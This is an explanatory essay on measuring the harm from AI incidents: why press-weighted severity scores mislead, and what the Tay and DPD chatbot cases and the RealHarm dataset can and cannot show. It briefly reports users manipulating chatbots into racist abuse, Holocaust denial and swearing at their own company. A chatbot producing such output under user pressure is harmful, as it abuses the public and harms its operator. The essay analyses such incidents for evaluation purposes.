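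| Coverage | Severity | Weight | Incidents in year 1 | Incidents in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major international media | High | 24 | 5 | 2 |
| Local or specialist media | Medium | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| None | Low | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **160** | **77** |

The total falls by more than half, though customers lost the same amount as before. In practice it would fall slightly further, because some of the five incidents without coverage would go unrecorded. A company could lower its score by hiring a better press office, and one that installed a useless filter between the two years could cite the drop as proof that the filter worked.

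To avoid being misled by press coverage, an analyst can record it separately from harm to users. The money lost, the injuries and the number of people affected don't depend on who wrote about them, though they may be harder to find out without coverage.

### When coverage leads to a fix

However, publicity can prevent harm directly. Companies dislike embarrassment, and may fix a failure within hours of its appearing in a newspaper, even if many customers had quietly put up with it before. Le Jeune and colleagues found severe consequences for the operator in about a fifth of the incidents that damaged a reputation, and these cases often ended with the system offline. Their examples include Microsoft's Tay and the chatbot of the parcel company DPD.

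Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist abuse and deny the Holocaust. News outlets around the world reported it, and Microsoft took Tay down within about a day. In January 2024 a customer got DPD's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was, then posted the exchange online. The post spread, reporters covered it, and DPD switched off the AI part of its chat service.

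Microsoft's Tay and DPD's chatbot were both withdrawn around the time of their press coverage, but that doesn't show that the coverage caused the withdrawals. Tay's posts were public, so Microsoft could see them without press reports. DPD blamed a system update, and its engineers might have found the fault a few days later. If so, publicity prevented only a few days of rude messages, which is very little harm relative to the amount of coverage. Publicity could have prevented more harm in Tay's case, because the abuse was reaching a large audience.

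*RealHarm* can't show whether press coverage leads companies to fix their systems either. Companies changed or shut down the system after 31% of the incidents it lists, but every incident was public, so there is no rate for unreported failures to compare with. Analysts also can't use it to check whether high-severity incidents led to more shutdowns, because a forced shutdown is one of the criteria for rating an incident high severity.

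Dates in company records would be better evidence. If they showed that a company had received complaints for months, done nothing, and then acted the day after an article appeared, publicity would be the likely cause. A statistical test could use failures that got little coverage only because they came to light on the day of an election or an earthquake. If companies fixed those more slowly than similar failures that surfaced on quiet days, the difference in coverage would very probably be the reason.

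Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report that press releases overstated causal claims less often after the academic work on exaggeration. The timing is consistent with the work having caused the drop, but press offices may already have been improving. Comparing British universities with others whose press officers had not heard of the work would help to separate these explanations.

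Even when press coverage leads to a fix, the number of articles is a poor measure of the harm prevented. The first article may force the fix, and the next fifty then add to the count without preventing any more harm.

### What reach is good for

Press coverage is evidence that information reached people, and the harm it prevented can be estimated from there in steps. Suppose a newspaper with a million online readers warns that the invented chatbot misstates refund dates. A report on press coverage would list a reach of one million. If 3% of those readers open the article and one in 100 of those who do is a customer waiting for a refund, the warning reaches 300 people who could use it. If half of them check their contract, and 5% of those who check would otherwise have lost money, the warning prevents seven or eight losses, totaling about 300 dollars.

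Wide press coverage would be worth more if it persuaded other organisations to install a good control. Bilal Mateen, a senior author on the 2026 trial, told NPR that he was working to bring AI Consult to health systems around the world, and coverage may well help. Penda could check whether it does by asking each clinic network that enquires about the tool where it first heard of it. That would link articles to clinics, but the value of each new clinic that adopts the tool would still depend on whether the tool makes its patients better off.
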